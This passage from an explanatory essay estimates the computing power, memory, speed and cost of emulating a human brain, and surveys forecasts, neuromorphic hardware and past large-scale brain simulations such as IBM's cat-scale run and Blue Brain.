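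The remaining method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, compares brains and computers by communication rather than arithmetic. AI Impacts (2015) tried a version using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links in a network. It estimated that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Computers perform roughly 500 FLOPs for every edge they can traverse, so if brains had the same ratio, a brain would be equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratio is similar, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

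Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He describes these as a philosopher's personal judgements. His interviewees were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. He also noticed that experts' answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and asked for evidence that some of it could safely be left out. Neuroscientists can't yet provide either kind of evidence, so the disagreement will probably last until someone has a working model of a whole nervous system to simplify.

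### Biological anchors

Carlsmith did this work for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation whose staff wanted to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be able to run a mind, but Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford to train one, which costs far more. Her median assumption was that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP/s when running, somewhat above Carlsmith's central figure. She estimated the computation needed for training from several biological comparisons, or anchors. For the lowest estimate, she assumed that a model could learn as efficiently as a child. A person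 lives about 10^9 seconds by the age of 32, so a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOPs of learning in that time. For the highest estimate, she assumed that training must repeat the work of evolution, and added up the activity of all the nervous systems that have ever existed to get about 10^41 FLOPs. Other anchors, based on how much data neural networks of a given size need, fall in between.

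Cotra combined these totals with projections of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Two years later she moved her own median estimate to about 2040.

This forecast depends less on the brain estimate than on the choice of anchor. Raising Carlsmith's estimate from 10^15 to 10^16 would raise the childhood anchor tenfold, but using the evolution anchor instead raises the requirement by a factor of 10^17. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, some 20 times the childhood anchor, and GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. A human lifetime's worth of computation was evidently not enough with the methods of 2023, though better methods could need less.

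### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

An emulation skips this training but needs more computation to run. How much it needs depends on how detailed the copy must be to behave like the original. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the possible levels of detail and the year they expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for each.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer date |
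|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10^26 | 2048 |
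| States of protein complexes | The different states each protein can be in | 10^27 | 2052 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where the proteins are inside each cell | 10^30 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome. Even within that range, estimates of the computing power needed vary by a factor of ten million.

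AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes some of these dates, along with later ones for commodity hardware: 2042 for a spiking network, 2068 for electrophysiology and 2087 for the metabolome. It lists both sets under a budget of $1 million. The 2019 forecast was badly wrong for that budget. Zanichelli and colleagues give the El Capitan supercomputer's speed as 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the typical price of such a machine as $600 million, which works out at about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars, several hundred times too little. The forecast was much closer as a date for any supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s, which Frontier was the first to do publicly, in 2022.

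### What it costs to model a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced most of this ladder with two worked cases, based on models that neuroscientists already use. The simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is a point neuron, meaning that it has no shape. Its membrane voltage u follows one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, u_rest is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When the voltage u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. A computer does about five arithmetic operations to advance the model by one time step. That means 5 FLOPs per millisecond with 1-millisecond steps, or 50 with 0.1-millisecond steps, close to the range of 4 to 40 that the report takes from earlier benchmarks.

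The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike and can produce bursts and other firing patterns that the simpler model cannot. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the sodium and potassium channels that cause the spike. It has at least four variables and takes more computation because the channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage.

All three can treat the neuron as a single point. Real dendrites can produce local electrical events, so two inputs arriving together on one branch may have a different effect than they would on separate branches. Multi-compartment models capture this by dividing the neuron into linked segments, each with its own channels. Some models use thousands of segments, but two to five may be enough in many situations.

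The table shows what each model would cost for 86 billion neurons, leaving out the synapses.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per millisecond | Human brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, coarse steps | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 2 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10^17 |

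Simulating every atom in a brain is infeasible for now. Even for a single ion channel, molecular dynamics programs usually simulate only picoseconds to nanoseconds of biological time, and at most a few microseconds on the best hardware. Many important events in a channel take milliseconds or longer.

The first of the report's two cases combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and fades over a fixed time course. The second uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with Tsodyks–Markram synapses. Each of these synapses has a stock of resources that spikes deplete and that recovers between spikes, so its effect can weaken during a rapid series of spikes. Simulating a human brain in the second case would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

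### Where the factor of ten thousand comes from

The second case needs 14,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. The report's data show that synapses, rather than the more realistic neurons, account for 98% of the total. Each neuron needs 3.45 million FLOP/s, so all 86 billion need about 3.0 × 10^17. Each synapse needs only 80,000 FLOP/s, but there are about 1.7 × 10^14 of them, so together they need 1.36 × 10^19.

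Simulating a synapse takes 80,000 FLOP/s because the program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, using 8 operations each time. Nearly all of this work is redundant. If a spike arrives once a second on average, then no spike arrives in 9,999 of every 10,000 updates, and the synapse only drifts a little closer to its resting state. Because this drift follows a known curve, a program could skip updating the synapse until the next spike arrives, and then calculate the total drift in one step.

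With 10 operations per update, the two approaches give:

- updating on each spike: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 = 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- updating every 0.1 ms: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 10 = 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The first total is close to Carlsmith's central estimate, and the second is close to the 2025 figure. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from how the program keeps track of synapses, and is little evidence of what brains are like.

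Ten operations is the right order of magnitude for updating a synapse at regular intervals, where the report's data imply 8, but it is too low when a single update has to cover the whole gap since the last spike. The Tsodyks–Markram synapse has three quantities that decay exponentially, and calculating an exponential takes about 20 operations. A realistic count is nearer 100 operations per spike, so the synapses would need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at an average firing rate of 1 spike per second, and four times as much at 4 spikes per second.

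Event-driven simulations update only when something happens. Zanichelli and colleagues write that this approach would cut the requirement of even their more complex case by several orders of magnitude. By their own numbers, that is too optimistic for the human brain. The voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the neurons still need updating at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s no matter how little computation the synapses need. The total can therefore fall by a factor of 47 at most, and with 100 operations per spike it falls by a factor of 44, to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Reaching roughly 10^15 FLOP/s would also require simpler neuron models, and whether those are good enough is an open question in biology.

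Estimates can also miss the computation that synapses require. In one place, the 2025 report gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, while the same team's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 5 to 10 × 10^15. The lower figure is about what 70 million neurons would need at the report's 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s each, without synapses. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain has about 2 × 10^11 synapses, and updating them at 80,000 FLOP/s each would add nearly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The website's figure is therefore much closer to what the method implies.

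### What the two cases leave out

Neither case includes long-term plasticity, so an emulation built to either specification could not form lasting memories. Adding it might take little extra computation. One common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it when the order is reversed. This rule updates synapses only when cells fire, so at 100 operations per spike it would add about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A rule that continuously tracked the calcium in each synapse could need far more computation, because it would require the regular updates that event-driven methods avoid.

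The cases also omit neuromodulators and glia, and nobody knows how much computation these would add. Even for neurons, five compartments may be too few. Simulating one compartment in every neuron takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so with about 230 compartments each, the neurons would need as much computation as all the regularly updated synapses. At this rate, the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology would be enough for about 170,000 compartments per neuron, far more than the detailed models now in use have. This suggests that the roadmap's figure was higher than necessary, unless the chemistry inside each branch matters.

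Emulation also requires computation for a step that resembles training. Researchers have to adjust the model's parameters until its behavior matches recordings from living neurons, and each adjustment may mean running the model again. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computation this takes. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023), a talk at a workshop on emulation, Michael Andregg suggested that running an emulation may need less computing power than people assume, especially if a circuit-level model is enough. He also suggested that people often overlook the work of building the model.

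### What happened when computers passed these figures

If the threshold is sufficient hardware, computers have already crossed several proposed versions of it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. His hardware prediction was correct. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single V100 graphics chip performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. That year, the Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's entire mechanistic range. El Capitan has since passed the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

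AI companies have built even larger machines. In 2023 Google trained language models on a cluster with a peak of more than 10^19 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical performance of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that the company xAI assembled, at 10^20 FLOP/s, which would be seven times what their more complex case needs.

However, these peaks assume low-precision arithmetic on special circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers. Language models consist largely of such multiplications, but brain simulations do not, because each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others and the spikes arrive irregularly. An H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ordinary precision, so 100,000 chips provide 6.7 × 10^18, half of what the five-compartment case needs when every synapse updates at every step. The event-driven version would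 need fewer than 5,000 chips for the arithmetic, but storing all the synapses in memory would take several times as many.

These advances in hardware did not lead to a human brain emulation, because researchers still lacked the necessary scans, biological measurements and rules for plasticity. Cheap machines that reached 10^14 operations per second did not become intelligent either, because nobody had a program that would make them think like people.

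Engineered AI did advance rapidly as computing power grew, which gives some support to Moravec's broader argument that the power available to researchers set the pace of progress in AI. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hanson asked whether it would make sense, in that case, to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec replied that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites would have given the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase in power, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. The industry has since concentrated huge clusters in a few companies, which is partly what Hanson described, though without firing the other researchers. Those companies' models improved greatly, but the companies used the extra computation mainly for training, which estimates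 of the power needed to run a brain do not cover.

The estimates that computers have already passed still matter if someone later supplies the missing software. In its essay, Foresight Institute asks whether the discovery of AI's "secret sauce" will come when the power to run a human mind is already "cheap and plentiful", which writers on AI call a hardware overhang. If a spiking network with event-driven synapses were enough, there could already be hardware to run many copies of the first successful emulation, and the economic changes Hanson describes could begin quickly. But if faithful emulation needed the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s, even Colossus at its theoretical peak would take 100 seconds to simulate one second of thought.

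## What limits the speed and cost of a running emulation

Even an accurate operation count leaves out much of the work of running an emulation. To update a synapse, a chip has to fetch the synapse's record from memory, compute the new values, and store them. Each spike also has to reach every chip that holds a receiving neuron. On present hardware, these transfers often take longer than the arithmetic.

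### The memory wall

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it loads from memory. The general-purpose circuits of an Nvidia H100 can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second, while its memory delivers about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so a program has to do about 20 operations per byte to keep the circuits busy. A Tsodyks–Markram synapse needs only 8 operations per time step, and its record takes up about 16 bytes. That is half an operation per byte, which would leave the circuits idle about 98% of the time.

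Reading the records of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses 10,000 times a second requires moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. Moving that much data would take about 9 million H100s, although about 200,000 could do the arithmetic.

Processing speed has grown faster than memory speed for decades. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the peak processing speed of server hardware had grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 60,000, memory bandwidth by 100 and interconnect bandwidth by 30. At the same rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for processing, 10 for memory and 14 for interconnect, so a forecast based on processing speed alone will be too early.

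Memory bandwidth has continued to lag behind processing speed in recent chips. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak processing speed grew about sevenfold between Nvidia's A100 and its B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. Memory capacity has lagged too. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

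Event-driven simulation reduces this memory traffic as well as the arithmetic. At an average of one spike per second for each synapse, the total falls to between 5 × 10^15 and 10^16 bytes a second, which a few thousand H100s could deliver at full efficiency. But inactive synapses still take up memory, so once the program stops updating them at every step, the number of chips needed depends mainly on how much data must be stored.

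### How many chips one emulation would fill

At 16 bytes per synapse, 1.7 × 10^14 synapses need 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). An emulation that could form lasting memories would need more, because each synapse would also have to store traces of recent spikes and perhaps a calcium level. Doubling the storage to 32 bytes per synapse brings the total to about 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill roughly 40,000 to 60,000 of them.

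Computers of this size exist. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and the 100,000 chips of Colossus have 8 petabytes. An emulation would need many more chips if the brain had 10^15 synapses, as *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) assumes. At 16 bytes each, those synapses would take up 16 petabytes, which would fill 200,000 of Colossus's chips.

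Compression could bring the number of chips down to between 10,000 and 40,000. Storing many synaptic values as 16-bit numbers, while keeping full-length addresses for the target neurons, might shrink 5 petabytes to about 3.5, or 44,000 chips. Using fewer chips would mean deleting synapses. A machine with 20,000 chips holds 1.6 petabytes, so more than half the synapses would have to be deleted, and one with 10,000 chips would have room for less than a quarter of them. Deletion might work because synaptic strengths vary enormously and many synapses are very weak. But nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing half its synapses, and thousands of weak inputs could matter when they arrive together.

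Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* also gives a figure of 20,000 chips for a human brain, and about 20 for a mouse brain, using the simplest kind of model neuron. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, there are about 9 bytes per synapse, which is enough for a weight and an address but leaves little room for plasticity. Schons adds that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

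Storing neurons' states at lower precision reduces the memory a simulation needs, but can change its results. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, on a single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The neurons' states needed 6.83 megabits of memory and the chip had 6.27, so Ye compressed each state from 41 bits to 24. Average firing rates barely changed, and the activity of the whole population stayed almost perfectly correlated with that of the uncompressed model, but only about 42% of individual spikes matched exactly. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63% of the spikes.

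The altered spikes would be acceptable by Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard if the brain's own noise alters spikes as much from one moment to the next. Ye's tests cannot show whether it does, because they compared one model with another. They do show that two formats of the same size can have very different effects, and that engineers would have to test any compression scheme on the brain model itself.

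### How fast it could run

An emulation running at human speed in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 microseconds to do all the computing and communication for each step. The limit falls to 10 microseconds at 10 times human speed and 1 microsecond at 100 times.

Suppose that 20,000 H100s split the brain's 86 billion neurons evenly, or 4.3 million each. A five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each chip has to do about 1.5 × 10^9 operations per step. With 16-bit arithmetic this takes about 11 microseconds, which is too slow for 10 times human speed, because each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time would have to finish in 10 microseconds. At 5 times human speed, each step has 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. About 5 times human speed is therefore a plausible ceiling for this machine, provided that 16-bit arithmetic is accurate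 enough. With 32-bit arithmetic, the neurons alone would take 22 microseconds, which is too slow even for 5 times human speed.

Memory traffic leads to a similar limit. An H100 needs about 27 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory, and twice that to read everything and write it back. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the chip has to read and rewrite its memory once for every second of brain activity. But the spikes arrive at scattered addresses, and scattered access may achieve only 10 to 30% of the memory's full speed. Each pass then takes 0.18 to 0.53 seconds, which would allow 2 to 6 times human speed. At an average of 4 spikes per second, the range would fall to between 0.5 and 1.4 times human speed. So five times human speed is near the optimistic end. The largest run so far on this kind of hardware, Fudan University's model of 86 billion simple neurons, was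 120 times slower than a brain.

Adding chips would help because each would handle fewer neurons and synapses. With 200,000 chips, updating the neurons would take about 1 microsecond per step, at ten times the price. But adding chips does not shorten every delay. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, note that starting a program on a graphics chip (GPU) takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One widely used simulator starts four programs in every step, so it cannot run much faster than 10 times real time. Sending a message between machines takes a further 0.5 microseconds on a modern network and 5 on an older one.

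Chips may not have to exchange spikes at every time step, because a spike takes time to reach the next neuron. In the fly model that Wang and colleagues used, this delay is 1.8 milliseconds, and their reference simulation exchanged spikes only once per millisecond of biological time. Sending spikes in batches eases the communication limit but does not reduce the arithmetic or memory traffic. Simpler neuron models would remove most of the arithmetic, if they are good enough.

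These limits weaken the argument from speed. Bostrom's emulation, at 10,000 times human speed, would have 10 nanoseconds for each step, in which light travels 3 metres. If it exchanged spikes only once per millisecond of brain time, light could travel 30 metres between exchanges, but at a million times human speed that distance would shrink to 30 centimetres. Adding racks of today's chips cannot produce such speeds because it makes the machine larger. A far more compact kind of computer would be needed. At 5 times human speed, the doctoral thesis that Bostrom's emulation writes in an afternoon would take about 11 months.

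A fivefold speed advantage would still be large in human competition, where Sotala thinks even 10% matters. It would also speed up the loop that Solomonoff described, in which emulated engineers design faster computers for themselves. But the engineers would have to improve memory and interconnect, which have improved most slowly, because faster processors alone would do little to speed them up. The case for a sudden increase in research from the first emulations must therefore rest mostly on the number of copies.

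### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 costs about $40,000 an hour. Across the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, the cost is about $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If an emulation on 20,000 chips runs at 5 times human speed, each hour of its thinking costs about $8,000.

The chips have to hold the synapses whether the emulation runs quickly or slowly, so up to the hardware's maximum speed, running faster costs little beyond electricity and makes each simulated hour of thought cheaper. At least for speeds of 2 to 5 times human speed, this is a reason to doubt Hanson's expectation that high speed would not be worth paying for at first.

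Running many copies accounts for most of the expense. The earlier example of 1,000 copies, each running at 5 times human speed, would need 20 million chips and cost about $350 billion a year for 5,000 person-years of work, or $70 million per person-year. Hanson's economy requires hardware that costs less than a skilled worker earns. For someone paid $200 an hour, even the hourly figure of $8,000 is 40 times the wage. Engineered AI is cheaper still, and its price may be the one an emulation has to beat.

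These prices are for chips designed mainly for other work. Computing has achieved cost reductions well beyond 40-fold before, but at the historical growth rate of memory bandwidth, a 40-fold improvement takes about 16 years.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers, the main alternative to GPUs, are organised partly like the brain. They usually have small amounts of memory beside many simple processors, which send each other spikes as short messages. They do little work when few neurons are spiking, and irregular connections slow them less than they slow GPUs.

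The best-tested benchmark is a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. Senk and colleagues collected results from a decade of competition to run it faster. The table combines some of these results with measurements on fly connectomes by Wang and colleagues and by Ye. A time below 1 second is faster than real time.

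| Hardware | Network | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | Cortical model | 20 s |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | Cortical model | 1 s |
| One consumer GPU, 2023 | Cortical model | 0.27 s |
| 35 FPGA boards, 2023 | Cortical model | 0.05 s |
| 12 Intel Loihi 2 chips, 2025 | Fly brain, 140,000 neurons | 0.054 to 5.8 s |
| One FPGA, 2026 | Fly central nervous system, 166,700 neurons | 0.87 s on average |

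The 35 boards ran the cortical model 20 times faster than real time, so the ceiling of about 5 times real time does not apply to every kind of hardware. Senk and colleagues think that a speedup of 100 times is plausible with more modern manufacturing. BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg that represents each neuron with its own analogue circuit, already runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but only a reduced version of the cortical model fits on it.

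These networks are all far smaller than a brain. The human brain has more than half a million times as many synapses as the cortical model, so simulating it with the same number of synapses per board would take about 20 million FPGA boards, and messages between them would travel much farther. Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque, built from versions of the same circuit, still runs far slower than real time.

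Energy would be less of an obstacle. The boards use about 48 nanojoules each time a spike reaches a synapse. If each synapse in an emulated human brain received one spike per second, the boards would draw about 8 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $800 an hour, a small fraction of the rent for 20,000 H100s. If manufacturers could produce the hardware cheaply enough, neuromorphic emulations might cost much less to run than emulations on GPUs.

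The speed of event-driven hardware depends on how active the simulated brain is. Loihi 2 took 0.054 seconds to simulate a second of the fly's response to sugar, during which only about 0.3% of the neurons fired. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire 40 times a second, simulating one second took 5.8 seconds. Ye's board also slowed down when more neurons fired, and a continuously bright image made it run slower than real time.

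Wang and colleagues also fitted the fly brain onto 12 chips by letting connections with equal weights share memory. This works only because the weights never change. If an emulation learned, each synapse would need its own record, and much of the memory saving would disappear.

### What the announced capacities mean

Manufacturers usually advertise neuromorphic machines by the number of neurons they can hold. According to Ye's comparison of earlier work, a single FPGA can simulate up to 2.6 billion neurons in real time if it generates their connections from a repeating pattern instead of storing them. An emulation cannot do this because it has to store the particular connections of one brain.

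Intel's Hala Point has a stated capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Synapses are the tighter limit, since 128 billion is less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. Even the neuron capacity is hard to reach when simulating the wiring of a real brain. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) lists the capacity of one Loihi 2 chip as about a million neurons, but the fly brain simulation averaged only 11,500 neurons per chip, largely because its connections filled the routing tables. At that density, Hala Point would hold about 13 million neurons, fewer than a mouse has, though better software could pack them more tightly.

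SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden as the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker, can hold about 150,000 neurons per chip. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes a planned full-scale machine with 70,000 chips, enough for about 10 billion neurons, an eighth of the human total. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company formerly called SpiNNcloud has installed a smaller system, with 656,640 SpiNNaker2 cores, at a German supercomputing centre. At about 150 cores per chip, that is enough for some 650 million neurons.

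Measured results for SpiNNaker2 are on a much smaller scale. The paper on the chip mainly reports tests of single chips and describes the software for large systems as still under development. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), one chip took 5 to 12 microseconds per step for networks of at most 512 neurons. The chip was hundreds of times faster than a consumer processor or GPU, but its advantage shrank when the researchers included the time to move data on and off it. If each step simulated 0.1 milliseconds, a chip taking 5 microseconds per step could run at no more than 20 times real time.

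Other announcements are harder to translate into the speed of an emulation. Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in 2023 with a target of 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, about what a human brain would need if each synapse handled 1.3 spikes a second. That figure does not cover storage. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a Zhejiang University machine with capacity for billions of neurons. A newer chip from Peking University addresses the memory wall directly by storing data and computing in the same memory array. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports the chip's best result against an A100, a chip from 2020, but a speedup on one task does not show how many such chips could work together to emulate a brain.

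Fast on-chip memory could largely remove the limit on memory traffic, but it would make the shortage of capacity worse. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of memory that it can read at petabytes per second. At 40 gigabytes per wafer, 3 petabytes of synaptic data would fill 75,000 wafers.

### Compressing an emulation into a cheaper network

Once an emulation works, engineers could also cut the cost by replacing the biological simulation with an ordinary artificial neural network trained to reproduce what the emulation does, a technique called distillation. This network could use the matrix circuits that brain simulations leave idle. Even without those circuits, about 15 H100s could supply the arithmetic if Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities.

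How well this would work depends on the data available to train the smaller network. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could record every spike that enters and leaves each region, which would give them plenty of data to train a replacement for it. Training on the emulation's speech and movements alone would provide far less information per hour of running. Responses over a few seconds would probably be the easiest to copy. Capturing how a person's beliefs and skills change over a year might require running the full emulation for a year of its own time. At 5 times human speed, one such run would take 73 days and cost about $70 million.

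A distilled copy would also no longer be an emulation. Like the model trained on a diary, it might fail in situations its training data did not cover. That might not matter for many jobs, but a distilled copy of a researcher would be useful for making discoveries only if it could still think well about problems the original had never met.

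## What the largest brain simulations have done

Researchers have spent two decades running very large simulations, some with as many model neurons as a human brain, but nobody has a working emulation to distil. The table lists the main simulations and their real-time factors (computing time divided by the biological time simulated).

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Real-time factor | Comparison with a real brain |
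|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | Point | Statistical rules | About 4.3 million | General rhythms |
| IBM "cat-scale" cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Statistics from cortical tissue | Hundreds | General rhythms |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | Random | 2,400 | None |
| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Multi-compartment | Inferred from the shapes of neurons | Slower than real time | Experiments on tissue and living animals |
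| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | MRI scans of one man | 65 to 119 | The same man's brain scans |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | Over 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | Allen Institute mouse data | About 32 | None announced |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | MRI scans | Not stated | Spike patterns judged by eye |
| JUPITER, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Random in tests so far | Not yet run at this size | None yet |

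### Human-sized in 2005

Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model named after him, was the first to simulate as many neurons as the human brain has. In October 2005, at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, he simulated one second of activity in 100 billion neurons, which took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the almost 10^15 synapses would have needed about 10,000 terabytes, so his program instead used statistical rules to regenerate the same connections for each neuron whenever it needed them. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from real brains. Izhikevich did not think that one second of simulated activity contributed much to neuroscience, and said he had wanted to learn what a simulation of that size would take.

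Later teams tried to hold every synapse in memory, which required much larger machines even for much smaller networks. In 2013 a group from Japan and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The group connected the neurons at random because it was testing the limits of its simulation software, NEST. Markus Diesmann, who led the work at Jülich, reasoned that if this class of machine could handle about 1% of the brain's network, the exascale computers (10^18 FLOP/s) expected within a decade should be able to handle all of it.

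### The fight over the cat brain

IBM announced its own record in November 2009. A team under Dharmendra Modha had used a Blue Gene supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes for each synapse in the simulated network. The network was larger than a cat's cortex, which IBM estimated to have about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses. The team's paper, *The cat is out of the bag*, won a Gordon Bell Prize, one of the main awards in supercomputing. In the paper, the team claimed only to have exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, but many headlines said that IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

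Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who ran a rival project on an IBM machine, was furious. He wrote to a senior IBM executive, with copies to journalists, calling the claim a hoax and a publicity stunt. He objected that IBM's neurons were points with no branches and no detailed ion channels, and that its synapses were trivial. He added that researchers had been running networks like this for decades, that Izhikevich had already simulated one more than 60 times larger, and that anyone with a big enough computer could do the same. In his view, the result did not come close to the brain of an ant. IBM replied that it stood by the scientific integrity of its announcement.

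Markram made two complaints, and the one about publicity is stronger. IBM's network did not reproduce any cat's wiring and did nothing a cat does, so the public learned very little from the term "cat-scale". Neuroscientists still haven't settled his other complaint, that point neurons are too simple. The comparison with Izhikevich was a little unfair, because IBM's synapses changed with activity, which is impossible if a program keeps regenerating the same connections from fixed rules. Both later human-sized networks in the table have fixed synapses, so in this respect they are less like a brain than IBM's.

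IBM described its next simulation, in 2012, more carefully. It simulated about 530 billion very simple neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, and stated that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of one.

### Markram's ten years

Markram's project, Blue Brain, began in 2005 as a partnership with IBM. Scientific American's *Big Blue's Neocortex* reported that the partners would spend two years simulating the electrochemistry of the neocortex on a Blue Gene computer to understand perception, learning and memory. In July 2009, four months before his letter about the cat, Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak to the audience.

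Markram then sought funding to do it. In *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, published in Scientific American, he argued that neuroscience had become good at taking the brain apart and now needed to put it back together. His goal was "a complete simulation of the human brain", which he compared to a very powerful flight simulator. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each planned to last ten years and cost about a billion euros, and work started that October.

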